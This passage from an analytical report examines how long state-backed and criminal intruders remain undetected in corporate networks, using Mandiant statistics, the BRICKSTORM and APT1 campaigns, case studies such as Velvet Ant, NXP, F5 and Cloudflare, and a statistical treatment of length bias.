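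The median of those other cases would then be well below 14 days, and Mandiant's distribution for 2025 allows a rough estimate. Of the 412 cases, 171 lasted a week or less, and about five more ended on each day of the following week. Removing 16% of the cases, or 66, leaves 346, and their median would fall just after the 173rd shortest, on about the eighth day. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

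| Espionage cases per 100, all over 14 days | Where 14 days falls among the other cases | Estimated median of the other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th percentile | 14 days |
| 5 | 53rd percentile | 12 days |
| 10 | 56th percentile | 10 days |
| 16 | 60th percentile | 8 days |
| 25 | 67th percentile | A week or less |

The assumption that every espionage case lasted more than two weeks is probably too strong. If four of the 16 lasted 14 days or less, then so did 46 of the other 84 cases, which would put 14 days at the 55th percentile of those 84. But cases of North Korean IT workers also tend to be long, so excluding them too would lower the median of the remaining cases.

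The more serious problem is that the 16% figure is the share of espionage groups among the threat clusters Mandiant saw in 2025, not their share of cases. A threat cluster is a set of activity that Mandiant attributes to one attacker, and several clusters can be active in a single company.

Financial crime can account for a larger share of clusters than of cases. In 2024, criminals seeking money made up 55% of clusters, but investigators saw an attempt to make money in only 35% of cases. In 2025, such criminals made up 41% of clusters, while roughly 30% of attacks were financially motivated, according to SecurityWeek.

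These ratios can't be used to convert the espionage figure into a share of cases. Mandiant counts a case as financially motivated only if it directly observed an attempt to make money, so if a victim stops a known criminal group early, the group can count among the clusters without its intrusion counting among the financially motivated cases. No such rule applies to espionage. The share of espionage cases could easily be higher than 16% if a single group was very active, or lower if there were many small, separate groups that year.

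The overall median also carries almost no information about how long the espionage lasted. In the example with 16 espionage cases, the median would be 14 days whether the spies stayed for a month or ten years.

### Intrusions that fit neither category

Some state-sponsored groups also use criminal methods. Mandiant describes APT45 as a North Korean group that began by spying on governments and defence companies and later also sought money. Mandiant believes with moderate confidence that the group has helped to develop ransomware. If such a group spied on a company for a year and then encrypted its files, the ransom note would reveal the intrusion and end the dwell time, and the case could appear in the statistics as an unusually slow ransomware attack.

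A few of the North Korean IT workers have also turned to extortion. In several cases in the second half of 2024, workers stole proprietary data and threatened to publish it unless the company paid. They made these threats after their employers had discovered and fired them, so the extortion did not affect dwell time. A company that knew only about the threat might have mistaken the worker for an ordinary data thief.

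States, like ransomware groups, can also buy access from criminals who have already broken in. In 2024, Mandiant saw a criminal group exploit a flaw in software for managing a company's computers and install a remote-access tool, probably to keep its access until it could sell it. If a state bought such access, measuring dwell time from the criminals' entry would overstate how long the spies had been there, while measuring it from the spies' first action would understate how long the company had failed to notice an intruder.

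Investigators cannot always tell from the malware who is responsible for an intrusion. APT44, a Russian military intelligence group, has spread infected software installers through file-sharing forums and then used publicly available malware against the victims that interested it. An investigator who found only the publicly available malware could reasonably mistake the intrusion for ordinary crime and not record it as espionage.

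Espionage groups overlap most with criminals who steal data and never encrypt anything. These criminals accounted for 11% of Mandiant's cases in 2024, and criminals who both stole and encrypted data accounted for another 6%. The methods are converging. Sadayappan and colleagues found confirmed or suspected data theft in about 77% of the ransomware intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 57% a year earlier. The share of Unit 42's extortion cases that involved encryption fell from over 90% in previous years to 78% in 2025, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026).

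A thief who doesn't encrypt can delay a ransom demand for weeks, as in the Oracle thefts of 2025, or sell the data and never contact the victim. If the thief stays silent, then, as with espionage, either somebody else detects the intrusion or nobody does.

Investigators often cannot tell whether a data thief is a criminal or a spy. Sophos could not attribute about 84% of its data-theft cases to any known group, and it describes attackers who enter quietly, take the data and leave without identifying themselves. Mandiant could not determine a motive for 35% of the groups it encountered in 2024. Some of them may have been spies who wanted one set of files and had no reason to stay. A state that wanted only a model's weights could do the same, and its intrusion might never be counted in the median dwell time for espionage.

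## Averages from single espionage campaigns

A campaign average covers the known victims of one group or one piece of malware, so unlike a yearly median, it does not mix spies with criminals. The average for BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that investigators found at many American companies in 2025, is 393 days. The average for APT1, a Chinese group that Mandiant exposed in *APT1* (2013), is 356 days. Mandiant's overall median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 14 in 2025, but both campaign averages, one from each end of that period, are about a year.

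### The 393-day average for BRICKSTORM

Mandiant has investigated BRICKSTORM intrusions since March 2025, mostly at law firms, technology companies, outsourcing firms and providers of software that customers use over the internet. Yoder and colleagues attribute them to UNC5221 and closely related groups with suspected links to China. According to The Hacker News, the group that Volexity calls VerdantBamboo overlaps with UNC5221 and with the group that CrowdStrike calls Warp Panda. The average therefore covers intrusions involving one piece of malware, which more than one team may have used.

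Google discloses very little about the calculation. Yoder and colleagues don't give the number of victims, the shortest and longest stays or the median, and they don't explain how they counted intrusions with no known start date. Using an average is also unusual. Mandiant explained in *M-Trends 2018* (2018) that it prefers medians because they limit the effect of outliers.

Without the number of victims or the range, an average of about 393 days could describe very different sets of intrusions. It could come from ten stays of about that length, or from eight stays of 200 days and two of 1,165. Most victims in the second set would have had an intruder for less than seven months. The two long stays would have begun in mid-2022, which is possible because CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA* dates the group's activity to at least 2022.

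Many later accounts repeat the figure, including The Stack's *SaaS firms urged to threat hunt for BRICKSTORM*. Kutscher's introduction to Mandiant's 2026 report gives it as "nearly 400 days". None of these is a separate measurement, so their repetition adds no evidence.

The average also depends on when people started looking. If it covers the cases from March to September 2025, the average intrusion began between February and August 2024. If the group broke into most of its victims in 2024 and hardly anyone knew what to look for until 2025, the average would mostly reflect the gap between the break-ins and the search. Had the search started six months later, the average for the same victims would have been about six months longer.

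The Stack reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expected many organisations that searched their networks to find that the intruders had been there for some time. Such discoveries could raise the average, partly because a search at any one moment is more likely to catch a long stay than a short one.

### Why detection took so long

UNC5221 installed BRICKSTORM mainly on firewalls, storage systems and other appliances that cannot run EDR, so a company may monitor every laptop closely and still be unable to monitor the device that connects them to the internet. Yoder and colleagues add that companies often have no complete list of their appliances and leave them out of central log collection. An intruder on such a device may not need to go any further. Kutscher notes that intruders have used the built-in traffic recording on some network devices to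 collect sensitive data and unencrypted passwords.

The group's favourite target inside a network was vCenter, VMware's software for managing virtual machines. vCenter also runs on an appliance, and Mandiant explains that anyone who controls it has administrative control over every virtual machine it manages. The group used this control to steal passwords from well-protected servers without setting off an alarm. It used vCenter to copy a server, then read the files in the copy without switching it on. The original server probably had security software, but the software in the copy never ran.

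The intruders mostly moved through the network by logging in with valid usernames and passwords. They had probably captured some of these with malware on the appliances, and they took others from a password vault and an administrator's script. A login with the right password looks like ordinary work unless someone notices that it comes from an unusual source, such as a firewall logging in to a Windows desktop.

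Discovering the group at one company did not help others much. When a security firm investigates an intrusion, it usually publishes the internet addresses that the malware contacted and digital fingerprints of the malicious files, and other companies search their own records for them. Across its BRICKSTORM cases, Mandiant found no domain name or copy of the malware that the group had used against more than one victim. The published details of one intrusion would therefore match nothing at the next company. Yoder and colleagues recommend searching for patterns of behaviour instead.

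By the time companies knew which patterns to search for, many of the records had expired. This makes intrusions harder to detect as well as to date, because an intruder usually leaves the most traces early on, while taking over accounts and moving between machines. In the intrusion that the American agency CISA investigated, the intruders reached two domain controllers within two days of the first dated activity and copied the password database from each. A company that kept logs for 90 days would have lost the records of those steps by mid-July 2024, more than a year before the last known use of the backdoor.

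Network traffic could still reveal BRICKSTORM. An appliance has little reason to contact the internet except to fetch updates and send crash reports to its maker, so Yoder and colleagues advise treating any other outgoing connection as very suspicious. Such a connection led Volexity to the intrusion it investigated. According to VPNCentral's *Chinese APT VerdantBamboo used BRICKSTORM malware to hide on firewalls*, the investigation began with unusual traffic from an appliance that copied files to Egnyte's cloud service. The appliance was contacting a domain the attackers controlled.

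The malware made this check harder. CISA, NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describe several layers of encryption and traffic that imitates an ordinary web server, and some copies used commercial cloud services to relay commands. But a company could have noticed a storage device connecting to an unfamiliar address without decrypting anything. Much of the delay probably occurred because few companies were watching these machines at all, a weakness that a determined company can fix.

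### What the intruders read

The BRICKSTORM cases also illustrate what a spy gains from a long stay at a technology company. Yoder and colleagues found that the group often sought the email of particular people. To read it, the group used applications with permission to open any mailbox in the organisation, so it did not need each person's password. It targeted software developers and system administrators at some victims, and people whose work touched on China's economic and intelligence interests at others.

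In multiple cases the intruders logged in to a company's internal code store with legitimate credentials and downloaded whole source code repositories. Google suggests the group could use stolen source code and developers' discussions to find new zero-days, and use access to a software provider's systems to reach those of its customers.

CrowdStrike found that the group had downloaded documents relating to one organisation's network engineers and its incident response team. Intruders can learn from such files how the network is structured and how the defenders would respond if they detected them.

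A frontier AI developer keeps the same kinds of material. Its repositories contain the code for training and running models, and its researchers' email would probably mention both failed and successful experiments. Neither source describes the theft of model weights, which are much larger than a code repository, so these cases are better evidence about spying on a developer's research than about stealing its models.

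### Intrusions with known dates

Three BRICKSTORM intrusions have at least approximate dates. The table compares them with the averages and with the longest APT1 intrusion.

| Case | Measured from | Measured to | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRICKSTORM, average | First evidence, presumably | Detection | 393 days |
| CISA's victim | 11 April 2024 | 3 September 2025, last known use of the backdoor | At least 510 days |
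| Volexity's victim | Early 2024 or before | Detection in September 2025 | At least 18 months |
| CrowdStrike's longest dated case | Late 2023 | Detection, probably in summer 2025 | About 17 months to 2 years |
| APT1, average of 91 victims | First known activity | Last known activity | 356 days |
| APT1, longest | First known activity | Last known activity | At least 1,764 days |

All three dated intrusions lasted longer than the average, but agencies and security firms tend to write about their more striking cases, so this doesn't mean that the average is too low. The cases may not be independent either, since none of the sources names its victims and the same company could appear in both Mandiant's average and another organisation's account.

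CISA's case shows how one stolen password can lead to another. The intruders started from a web server at the edge of the network and used a service account, an account meant for software, to reach a domain controller. They entered the internal network with a second service account, but investigators could not determine how they had obtained it. From the internal network's password database, they got the account of an outside IT provider, which they used to access vCenter. CISA, NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also report that the intruders exported cryptographic keys from a server that confirms users' identities to other systems. Anyone who holds such keys may be able to forge logins even after every user has changed their password.

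In the Volexity case, the intruders used the infected appliance to reach the Microsoft 365 account where the victim kept its email and documents. Their connections appeared to come from the victim's own network. The Hacker News reports that they did this to blend in and get past rules that restrict logins from unusual places.

The same article mentions another group with suspected links to China, which used a related backdoor and had been exploiting a zero-day in a Dell backup product since mid-2024. Google reported the attacks in February 2026, about 20 months later. This shows that a method of entry can stay secret for as long as intruders can. The 20 months are not a dwell time, though, because the group may have broken into each victim on a different date.

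### Returning after the clean-up

The intruders that Volexity found returned within days of the first clean-up. Daily Security Review's *VerdantBamboo PLENET Backdoor Sustained 18-Month M365 Intrusion* attributes the return to a firewall whose administration page was still open to the internet and did not require a second login factor. The intruders used a stolen administrator password to set up their own VPN connection on the firewall and re-enter the network. They then installed two new programs, one as a spare in case the victim found the other. The victim had dealt with the infected appliance, but the group still had a working password and access to the victim's trusted IT provider through that provider's infected firewall.

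Yoder and colleagues report that the group typically worked through one infected appliance and kept two or more others in reserve. Kutscher writes that BRICKSTORM routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up. The malware also monitors itself and reinstalls if something interrupts it.

The group also appears to follow investigations into its own intrusions. During one investigation, it planted a copy of BRICKSTORM with a timer on a vCenter server, and Yoder and colleagues conclude from this that the group was actively monitoring the victim and could adapt quickly. According to HEAL Security, in September 2025 Volexity found a way to recognise the group's control servers on the internet, and within days every matching server had gone offline. The group may have learned of the investigation from inside the victim's network, or noticed something else and moved its servers as a precaution.

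If intruders can read administrators' email, a company that plans their eviction by email warns them. It has to plan the work where they cannot see it and close all their routes into the network at nearly the same time. The intruders remain inside during this preparation, so a careful eviction can prolong a spy's access even though the dwell time has already ended.

### APT1

The older average comes from a group that Mandiant identified as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, based in Shanghai. Mandiant had traced its intrusions at 141 organisations since 2006, 115 of them in the United States. The group kept its access for 356 days on average. Its longest access to a single victim lasted at least 1,764 days, or four years and ten months.

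Mandiant disclosed more about this calculation than it later did for BRICKSTORM. The average covers 91 of the 141 victims and excludes 50 where the group was still active or Mandiant did not know when its activity had ended. Leaving out ongoing intrusions probably lowers the average, because the longest stays are the most likely to be unfinished. Mandiant also warned that many of its start dates were too late.

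The 1,764-day intrusion has little effect on the average. If it is among the 91 stays, removing it lowers the average from about 356 days to about 340. A few other stays of several years could still have raised the average well above the median, which Mandiant did not publish.

The figure measures the time from the group's first known activity to its last, whereas dwell time ends when the victim discovers the intrusion. It is longer than the dwell time if the group kept working during a clean-up, and shorter if the group left before the victim noticed. The comparison with BRICKSTORM is therefore rough.

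APT1 returned to each network from time to time over months or years, and in the vast majority of cases it kept stealing data for as long as it had access. It took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation in ten months. Its thefts included technology blueprints, test results, manufacturing processes, business plans and the email of senior staff.

In one intrusion that began in 2008, the group repeatedly read the email of a company's chief executive and top lawyer over two and a half years. During that time, news organisations reported that China had negotiated a price cut of at least 10% on one of the company's main commodities. Mandiant acknowledged that this might be a coincidence. A single theft in 2008 would have been of limited use in later negotiations, but continued access to the email could have revealed changes in the company's position.

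### Whether espionage stays have become shorter

Comparing the two campaign averages suggests that state-backed intruders stay as long as they used to, but Mandiant's medians suggest that stays have become shorter. The table gives the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Earlier figure | 2025 figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all Mandiant's cases | 416 days (2011) | 14 days | Down 97% |
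| Median of all cases in 2011, espionage cases in 2025 | 416 days | 122 days | Down 71% |
| Average of one Chinese campaign | 356 days (APT1) | 393 days (BRICKSTORM) | Up 10% |

The second comparison sets a median for all cases against one for espionage, but it is fairer than it looks because the 2011 median for all cases was probably close to a median for espionage. Mandiant attributed most of the breaches it had investigated between 2004 and 2013 to espionage groups of this type. The edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends* that reports the 416 days also lists the industries that advanced attackers were targeting, led by communications, aerospace and defence, and computer makers, which are much more obvious targets for a spy than for a thief.

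On that reading, the typical espionage stay that Mandiant investigates has fallen by about half, from a median of 243 days in 2012 to 122 days. The size of the fall is uncertain because Mandiant's clients changed greatly in those years, and the 122-day figure may include cases involving North Korean IT workers. Still, the typical stay would have to be about twice as long as Mandiant reports for there to have been no improvement since 2012.

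The campaign averages are weak evidence against this, because the two groups were not equally good at hiding compared with others of their time. APT1, from around 2010, had an average stay below the 2011 median for all cases, even though a few very long stays usually pull an average above the median. It was therefore probably ordinary at hiding, or even fairly careless. BRICKSTORM's average is more than three times the 2025 espionage median. Its users were exceptionally good at hiding, and Mandiant singled out the campaign partly for that reason.

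The 10% increase is not meaningful by itself, because both averages use start dates that are often too late, and they end at different events. Even if two campaigns were measured in the same way, a few long intrusions could easily produce a gap of 37 days.

The groups' methods are better evidence of how defence has changed. APT1 usually got in by emailing malicious attachments or links, and it installed its malware on the computers of people who opened them. It reused its equipment so freely that Mandiant could publish more than 3,000 technical details for other companies to search for. These methods were enough at the time for APT1 to stay about a year. To stay about as long, UNC5221 needed knowledge of several makers' appliances, different domains for every victim and at least one zero-day. Monitoring of ordinary computers has probably made long stays much harder, but the most capable groups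 have responded by moving to unmonitored machines.

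## Case reports of long and short stays

The public evidence on what ends an intruder's stay is a handful of reports on single intrusions, because yearly medians and campaign averages give only the length of a stay. In the longest of these cases, a Chinese espionage group had access to an isolated network for nearly ten years. At the other extreme, the internet company Cloudflare took nine days to catch an intruder it believed to be state-backed.

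### Nearly ten years in an isolated network

Sygnia published its investigation of the first case, Operation Highland, in June 2026. It does not name the victim, a critical infrastructure operator, but it links the intruders, whom it calls Velvet Ant, to China. The part of the network they reached had no direct connection to the internet. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, calls it air-gapped, which normally means that there is no route in from other networks. However, the intruders took over internet-facing web servers and used one to pass commands to a machine inside the isolated segment.

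There the intruders replaced the programs that check passwords on Linux servers. The altered versions accepted a secret password from the intruders and let everyone else log in as usual. Some also recorded legitimate users' usernames and passwords. Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years* describes altered remote-login software that saved every command typed during a session. The group also ran scripts on devices in the isolated segment to collect sensitive data.

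According to Mitchell (2026), in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*, the intruders' own logs helped investigators trace activity back to 2016. An older version of the remote-login software had written stolen passwords and commands to these logs. Without them, investigators would probably have estimated a much later start date.

These files are good evidence that the group was there in 2016, but they don't prove that it was active in every year since. Chen Tiktin, who leads Sygnia's incident response team, mentions a keystroke log "dating back over five years", which would cover only about half of the period. The first break-in may also have been before 2016. The group went through internet-facing servers before it reached the isolated segment, and Help Net Security notes that Sygnia does not explain how it got into those servers.

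The end date is even vaguer. Muncaster credits Sygnia with discovering the breach, but neither he nor Mitchell gives the day of detection or says what prompted the investigation. "Nearly a decade" implies an end date in 2025 or the first half of 2026.

Tiktin told Muncaster that the intruders' presence was "indistinguishable from legitimate administrative activity". That is true of their logins, but less so of the programs they had altered. The Hacker News recommends comparing login programs with known good copies, which would probably have exposed the group at almost any time in those years. The length of the stay therefore reflects missing checks as much as the intruders' skill.

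Removing the intruders was harder than finding them. Administrators needed the login software that the intruders had compromised, so a faulty replacement could have locked them out of servers that ran critical infrastructure. The servers used several versions of Linux, and most could not download clean copies because they had no internet access. Sygnia built a laboratory to rehearse the replacement before anyone changed the live servers. The victim also had to replace the login software before resetting its passwords, because otherwise the intruders would have captured the new ones.

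### Access that continued after detection

Velvet Ant spent about three years in another organisation's network. Sygnia began its response in late 2023, so the group probably entered around late 2020. The victim knew about the intrusion for part of that time, since Sygnia writes that the group stayed active despite several attempts to remove it. The dwell time may therefore have been considerably shorter than three years.

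The first clean-up that Sygnia describes appeared to succeed, and the alarms set to catch a returning intruder did not go off. But the group still had malware that had been dormant for months on some Windows Server 2003 machines, which kept few logs and did not have the company's EDR. Sygnia and the victim then rebuilt dozens of computers, retired many of the old servers and blocked hundreds of technical indicators linked to the group, such as internet addresses.

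Several days later, the new monitoring detected the group installing PlugX on more machines. Chinese groups have used this remote-access program since 2008. These copies received commands from a file server inside the company and had no outside address to connect to. Investigators watched that server's connections and found one from a load balancer, an appliance that spreads incoming traffic over several servers.

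A team at the company had started to install the load balancer long before, for a disaster recovery project it never finished. Because the load balancer was not supposed to be running, the clean-up had missed it. It also sat outside the main firewall, so it could still reach the intruders' control server after the company had blocked the server's address everywhere else.

EDR seems to have hindered the group on machines that had it. On newer computers, the intruders tampered with the EDR software before installing PlugX, and on one workstation where the tampering failed, they gave up. They stayed in the network because some of the company's machines had no EDR.

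The best-known decade-long intrusion was at Nortel Networks, a Canadian maker of telecommunications equipment, and more than half of that decade came after detection. The Wall Street Journal reported it in February 2012. According to the Benton Institute's summary of the article, *Chinese Hackers Suspected In Long-Term Nortel Breach*, intruders who appeared to be working in China entered the network from at least 2000 using passwords stolen from seven top executives, including the chief executive. Over the years they downloaded technical papers, research reports, business plans and employees' email.

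Nortel discovered the breach in 2004. According to the Journal, an employee noticed that a senior executive seemed to be downloading an unusual set of documents, which the executive denied. Brian Shields, a long-serving employee, then led an investigation that lasted six months, according to CTV News. Datamation reports that the company failed to take adequate measures afterwards and that the attacks continued intermittently until 2009, the year Nortel filed for bankruptcy. That year, Shields found hidden spyware on laptops, according to Route Fifty's *Hackers roamed Nortel's networks for over 10 years* (2012). The spyware was sending email and other sensitive information to servers near Beijing over an encrypted connection.

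Nortel's dwell time was therefore about four years, and the intruders kept their access for at least five more. None of these accounts describes a successful eviction. The company was broken up and sold, and IEEE Spectrum warned that firms buying Nortel's computer equipment might inherit the compromise.

Nortel's dates are less certain than those of the other cases. All the accounts come from one newspaper article, which relied heavily on Shields, and an investigation that began in 2004 would have needed unusually old records to establish what happened in 2000. The 2004 discovery date is more certain because Shields took part in the investigation that followed.

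### Two years at a chipmaker and a security company

NXP, a large Dutch chipmaker, is a closer parallel to an AI developer because the intruders wanted its designs. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in November 2023 that a Chinese group known as Chimera was in the company's network from late 2017 to early 2020. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company* reports that the group began by using login details from earlier data leaks. NXP required a second login factor, but Computable notes that this did not keep the intruders out.

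The intruders searched NXP's protected servers for chip designs and trade secrets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) adds that they monitored employees' communications. Van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years* reports that large amounts of sensitive data left the network, but that nobody has publicly established which designs or software the intruders took. NXP told investors that it expected no material effect on its business.

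According to Fudzilla, the intruders returned every few weeks to look for new data, erased their tracks and sent the files out in encrypted archives through services such as Microsoft OneDrive. Such infrequent activity gives the victim's monitoring few chances to detect them, and uploads to a popular cloud service look much like ordinary office work.

NXP learned of the group through the investigation of a breach at another company, the Dutch airline Transavia. Hackers got into Transavia's reservation systems in September 2019, and the airline noticed that autumn. While investigating that breach, the security firm Fox-IT found connections between the intruders and internet addresses in Eindhoven, where NXP has its headquarters. NXP became aware of the intrusion into its own network in January 2020, according to a company filing that Fudzilla quotes. The group might have stayed at NXP for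 much longer if it had kept its operations against the two companies separate.

The dates of the NXP intrusion are fairly firm. Fox-IT's report on Chimera dated the start of an intrusion at an unnamed European chipmaker to early in the fourth quarter of 2017, and NRC later identified the company as NXP. The intrusion was detected in January 2020, after about 27 months. Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese hackers caught stealing chip designs from Dutch semiconductor firm NXP* puts the end in spring 2020, which may be when the clean-up finished. NXP may not have been the group's longest intrusion. IO+'s *Chinese cyber espionage exposes years-long grip on Dutch chip giant* counts seven Taiwanese chip companies among the other victims, and some of Chimera's intrusions went undetected for three years.

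State-backed intruders also broke into F5, the American company that makes the load balancers in Sygnia's case. F5 learned of the breach on 9 August 2025, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator. The intruders had long-term access to the systems where F5 develops its BIG-IP products and to the platform where its engineers share knowledge. They took some of the source code, information about flaws that F5 was still fixing, and details of how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment. F5 disclosed the breach on 15 October, 67 days after learning of it. The Justice Department had decided in September that a delay was warranted.

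The filing gives no start date and does not identify who noticed the intruders. F5's representatives told customers that the intruders had been inside for at least 12 months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Potentially ‘catastrophic’ cyber firm breach blamed on China* (2025). People whom F5 had briefed told Bloomberg that the intrusion began in late 2023, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Insurance Journal (2025). The two accounts are compatible because 12 months is a minimum. If the intrusion did begin in late 2023, the dwell time was between 19 and 22 months.

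The same people said the intruders got in through some of F5's own software, which the company had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet, against the advice it gives customers. The group then moved to the company's virtual machines and did almost nothing for more than a year. One of the people called this a common tactic against companies that delete their logs after about a year.

This year may look quiet partly because F5's own logs from 2024 had expired, in which case investigators would have found little activity whatever the intruders had been doing. In *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5's security chief, Christopher Burger, bases some of his conclusions on "available logs" and does not say how far back they went.

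The malware used against F5 was reportedly BRICKSTORM, and F5 hired both Mandiant and CrowdStrike. The F5 intrusion may therefore be one of those included in Mandiant's 393-day average, and it may also be the unnamed case that CrowdStrike dates to late 2023.

Burger admits that F5's controls were "strong in some places and not in others". The company now runs CrowdStrike's EDR on the BIG-IP appliances at the edge of its own network and has started offering it to customers. If other manufacturers do the same, intruders will lose some of the unmonitored machines that recent long stays have depended on.

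### Intruders caught within weeks

Some technology companies have found state-backed intruders much sooner. On 12 January 2024, Microsoft's security team detected a group it calls Midnight Blizzard in the company's corporate email. The American and British governments attribute the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In its disclosures that month, Microsoft said the attack began in late November 2023, which makes the dwell time six or seven weeks.

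The group had guessed the password of an old test account that did not require a second login factor. From there it took over a test application that had broad permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems, and used those permissions to read the email of some senior leaders and of staff in departments including security and legal. It first looked for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard itself. Investigators traced the activity through records of mailbox access, but Microsoft has not explained what first made its staff suspicious.

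Microsoft cut off the group's access to the mailboxes about a day after detection. The intruders had been reading email for less than two months, but in March 2024 Microsoft disclosed that they were using information from the stolen email to get, or try to get, into source code repositories and other internal systems.

The same group stayed far longer at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, another large American technology company. The company disclosed that it was notified of the intrusion on 12 December 2023 and that the group had been taking data from its mailboxes since May. The group's dwell times at the two companies in the same year were thus about seven weeks and at least seven months. The group's skill can't explain the whole difference, so the victims' monitoring, or luck, must have mattered too.

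In February 2024, Cloudflare, whose network protects and speeds up websites, published an unusually precise account of an intrusion into its own systems. On 14 November 2023, an intruder began trying credentials stolen the month before from Okta, a supplier of login services. Cloudflare had replaced most of the stolen credentials but had missed four. The intruder used those four to read pages of the company's internal wiki and its bug reports, and on 22 November set up persistent access to the server that hosted them.

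At 15:58 the next day, the intruder added the account it was using to a group of administrators. This set off an automatic alert two minutes later, and by 16:35 the security team had disabled the account. The intruder's last known activity was the following morning. The intruder had viewed 120 code repositories and copied 76 of them to a server it controlled inside the network. Cloudflare could not confirm that the copies had left the network, but it treated them as stolen and replaced more than 5,000 credentials. It did not name the group or the state it suspected.

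The intruder set off Cloudflare's alert by trying to gain more control. By then it had been reading internal documents unnoticed for more than a week, and an intruder that only kept reading might have lasted longer. Nine days is therefore a poor estimate of how long Cloudflare would have taken to catch a more cautious intruder.

### How long stays end

Intruders are often detected when they do something new. The Cloudflare intruder made itself an administrator, and Velvet Ant installed PlugX on machines that Sygnia had begun to monitor. At Nortel, a colleague noticed unusual downloads made under an executive's name. These actions carry more risk of detection than keeping a foothold, which helps explain why a group might stay inactive for months.

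Intruders who stay quiet in one company's network can still be exposed by an investigation at another. NXP learned of its intruders because of an airline's investigation. A group that attacks many companies with the same people and equipment runs this risk at each of them. UNC5221 reduced the risk by using different domains and different copies of its malware for each victim.

Changes to a company's own equipment can also end a stay. Equifax detected its attackers after it replaced the expired certificate on its inspection device, although the attackers had made no new mistake. A company that installs EDR on its appliances for the first time, or replaces an old server, may find an intruder who has been there for years.

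A planned hunt is a search for intruders that doesn't wait for an alert. Sygnia recommends such hunts after Operation Highland, but no published account credits a routine one with ending any of the long stays described here. No one has published what led to the discovery of Velvet Ant in that case or of the intruders at F5, so a routine hunt may have exposed either. This gap in the evidence is significant because other companies could shorten long stays by hunting regularly if that is what ended those two intrusions, but would have much less to copy if it was luck.

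Operation Highland shows that a capable group can keep access to a well-separated network for about a decade. One case is too little evidence to estimate how often this happens, especially since security firms tend to publish their more striking investigations. Intruders also stayed a long time in other famous cases: about 15 months in the SolarWinds case, nine months in Salt Typhoon's intrusion into one American state's National Guard network, and at least five years at some of Volt Typhoon's victims.

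Disclosure rules slightly reduce this selection bias. Since December 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to report material cyber incidents to the securities regulator, and Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and F5 all filed such reports. But a company can leave out the start date, as F5 did, and it need not report an intrusion it considers immaterial. Companies are probably more likely to consider short stays immaterial.

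Long stays may also become easier to attempt. Rob Hughes, security chief at the firm RSA, told Muncaster that Velvet Ant's discipline over ten years took significant human effort and that AI can reduce the time and skill required. This is a forecast from someone who sells security products. Defenders can also use AI, to check login programs and old appliances.

The table sets out the dates and their main weaknesses.

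| Case | First trace | Detection | Dwell time | Who noticed | Main weakness in the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Highland | 2016 | Unpublished, probably 2025 or 2026 | Nearly 10 years | Sygnia, trigger unpublished | No public detection date, and the first break-in may be older |
| Velvet Ant's earlier victim | About late 2020 | By late 2023 | Unknown, within about 3 years of access | Unpublished | The 3 years include failed evictions |
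| Nortel | 2000 or earlier | 2004 | About 4 years, then at least 5 more of access | An employee | One newspaper article, based largely on one former employee |
| NXP | About October 2017 | January 2020 | About 27 months | Fox-IT, while investigating Transavia | Start known only to the quarter |
| F5 | Late 2023 | 9 August 2025 | 19 to 22 months | Unpublished | Start date comes from anonymous sources |
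| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | May 2023 | 12 December 2023 | At least 7 months | Someone who notified the company | May is the first known theft, so entry may be earlier |
| Microsoft | Late November 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 6 to 7 weeks | Its own security team | Exact first day unpublished |
| Cloudflare | 14 November 2023 | 23 November 2023 | 9 days | Its own security team, through an automatic alert | Little doubt, because the logs are timed to the minute |

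## Intrusions the figures miss: sampling bias and red-team tests

Yearly medians, campaign averages and case reports cover only intrusions that somebody found. How people find intrusions affects which lengths enter the statistics, so the same set of intrusions can produce a median of 10 days in one report and an average of more than a year in another. Red-team tests, in which an organisation lets someone attack it to see whether its staff notice, avoid part of this problem because the testers know when they got in and count the attacks that nobody noticed.

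### Two ways of counting the same intrusions

Suppose 1,000 intrusions begin every year at a steady rate. Nine in ten go undetected for 10 days, and the rest for 1,000 days. A response firm that investigates every intrusion detected in one year sees 900 short ones and 100 long ones, because as many long intrusions end each year as begin. The median time to detection in its cases is 10 days, and the mean is 109 days.

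Now suppose a security firm publishes a reliable way to recognise the intruders, and every company searches its network on the same day. The search finds every intrusion in progress that day. These include about 25 of the 10-day intrusions, which began within the last 10 days, and about 274 of the 1,000-day intrusions, which began within the last 1,000 days. Long stays are a tenth of all intrusions but 92% of those the search finds. Statisticians call this over-representation length bias.

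The search also cuts each stay short. Because it is equally likely to fall on any day of an intrusion, it finds the long stays after 500 days on average and the short ones after 5. The average elapsed stay is (25 × 5 + 274 × 500) ÷ 299, or about 459 days.

The same reasoning works for any mixture of lengths. Let T be the full length of an intrusion and E[T] its average over all intrusions. The number in progress on a given day is proportional to E[T]. Each intrusion is on average T/2 days old, so the total elapsed time is proportional to E[T × T/2]. Dividing the total by the number gives:

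average elapsed stay = E[T²] / (2E[T])

In the example, E[T²] is 0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 1,000², or 100,090, and E[T] is 109, which again gives 459 days.

| What the firm counts | Intrusions | Share of the 1,000-day type | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything detected in a year | 1,000 | 10% | 10 days | 109 days |
| Everything in progress on one day | 299 | 92% | 455 days | 459 days |

The median elapsed stay in the search is almost as long as the mean, so the difference between the two headline figures would remain even if both firms published medians.

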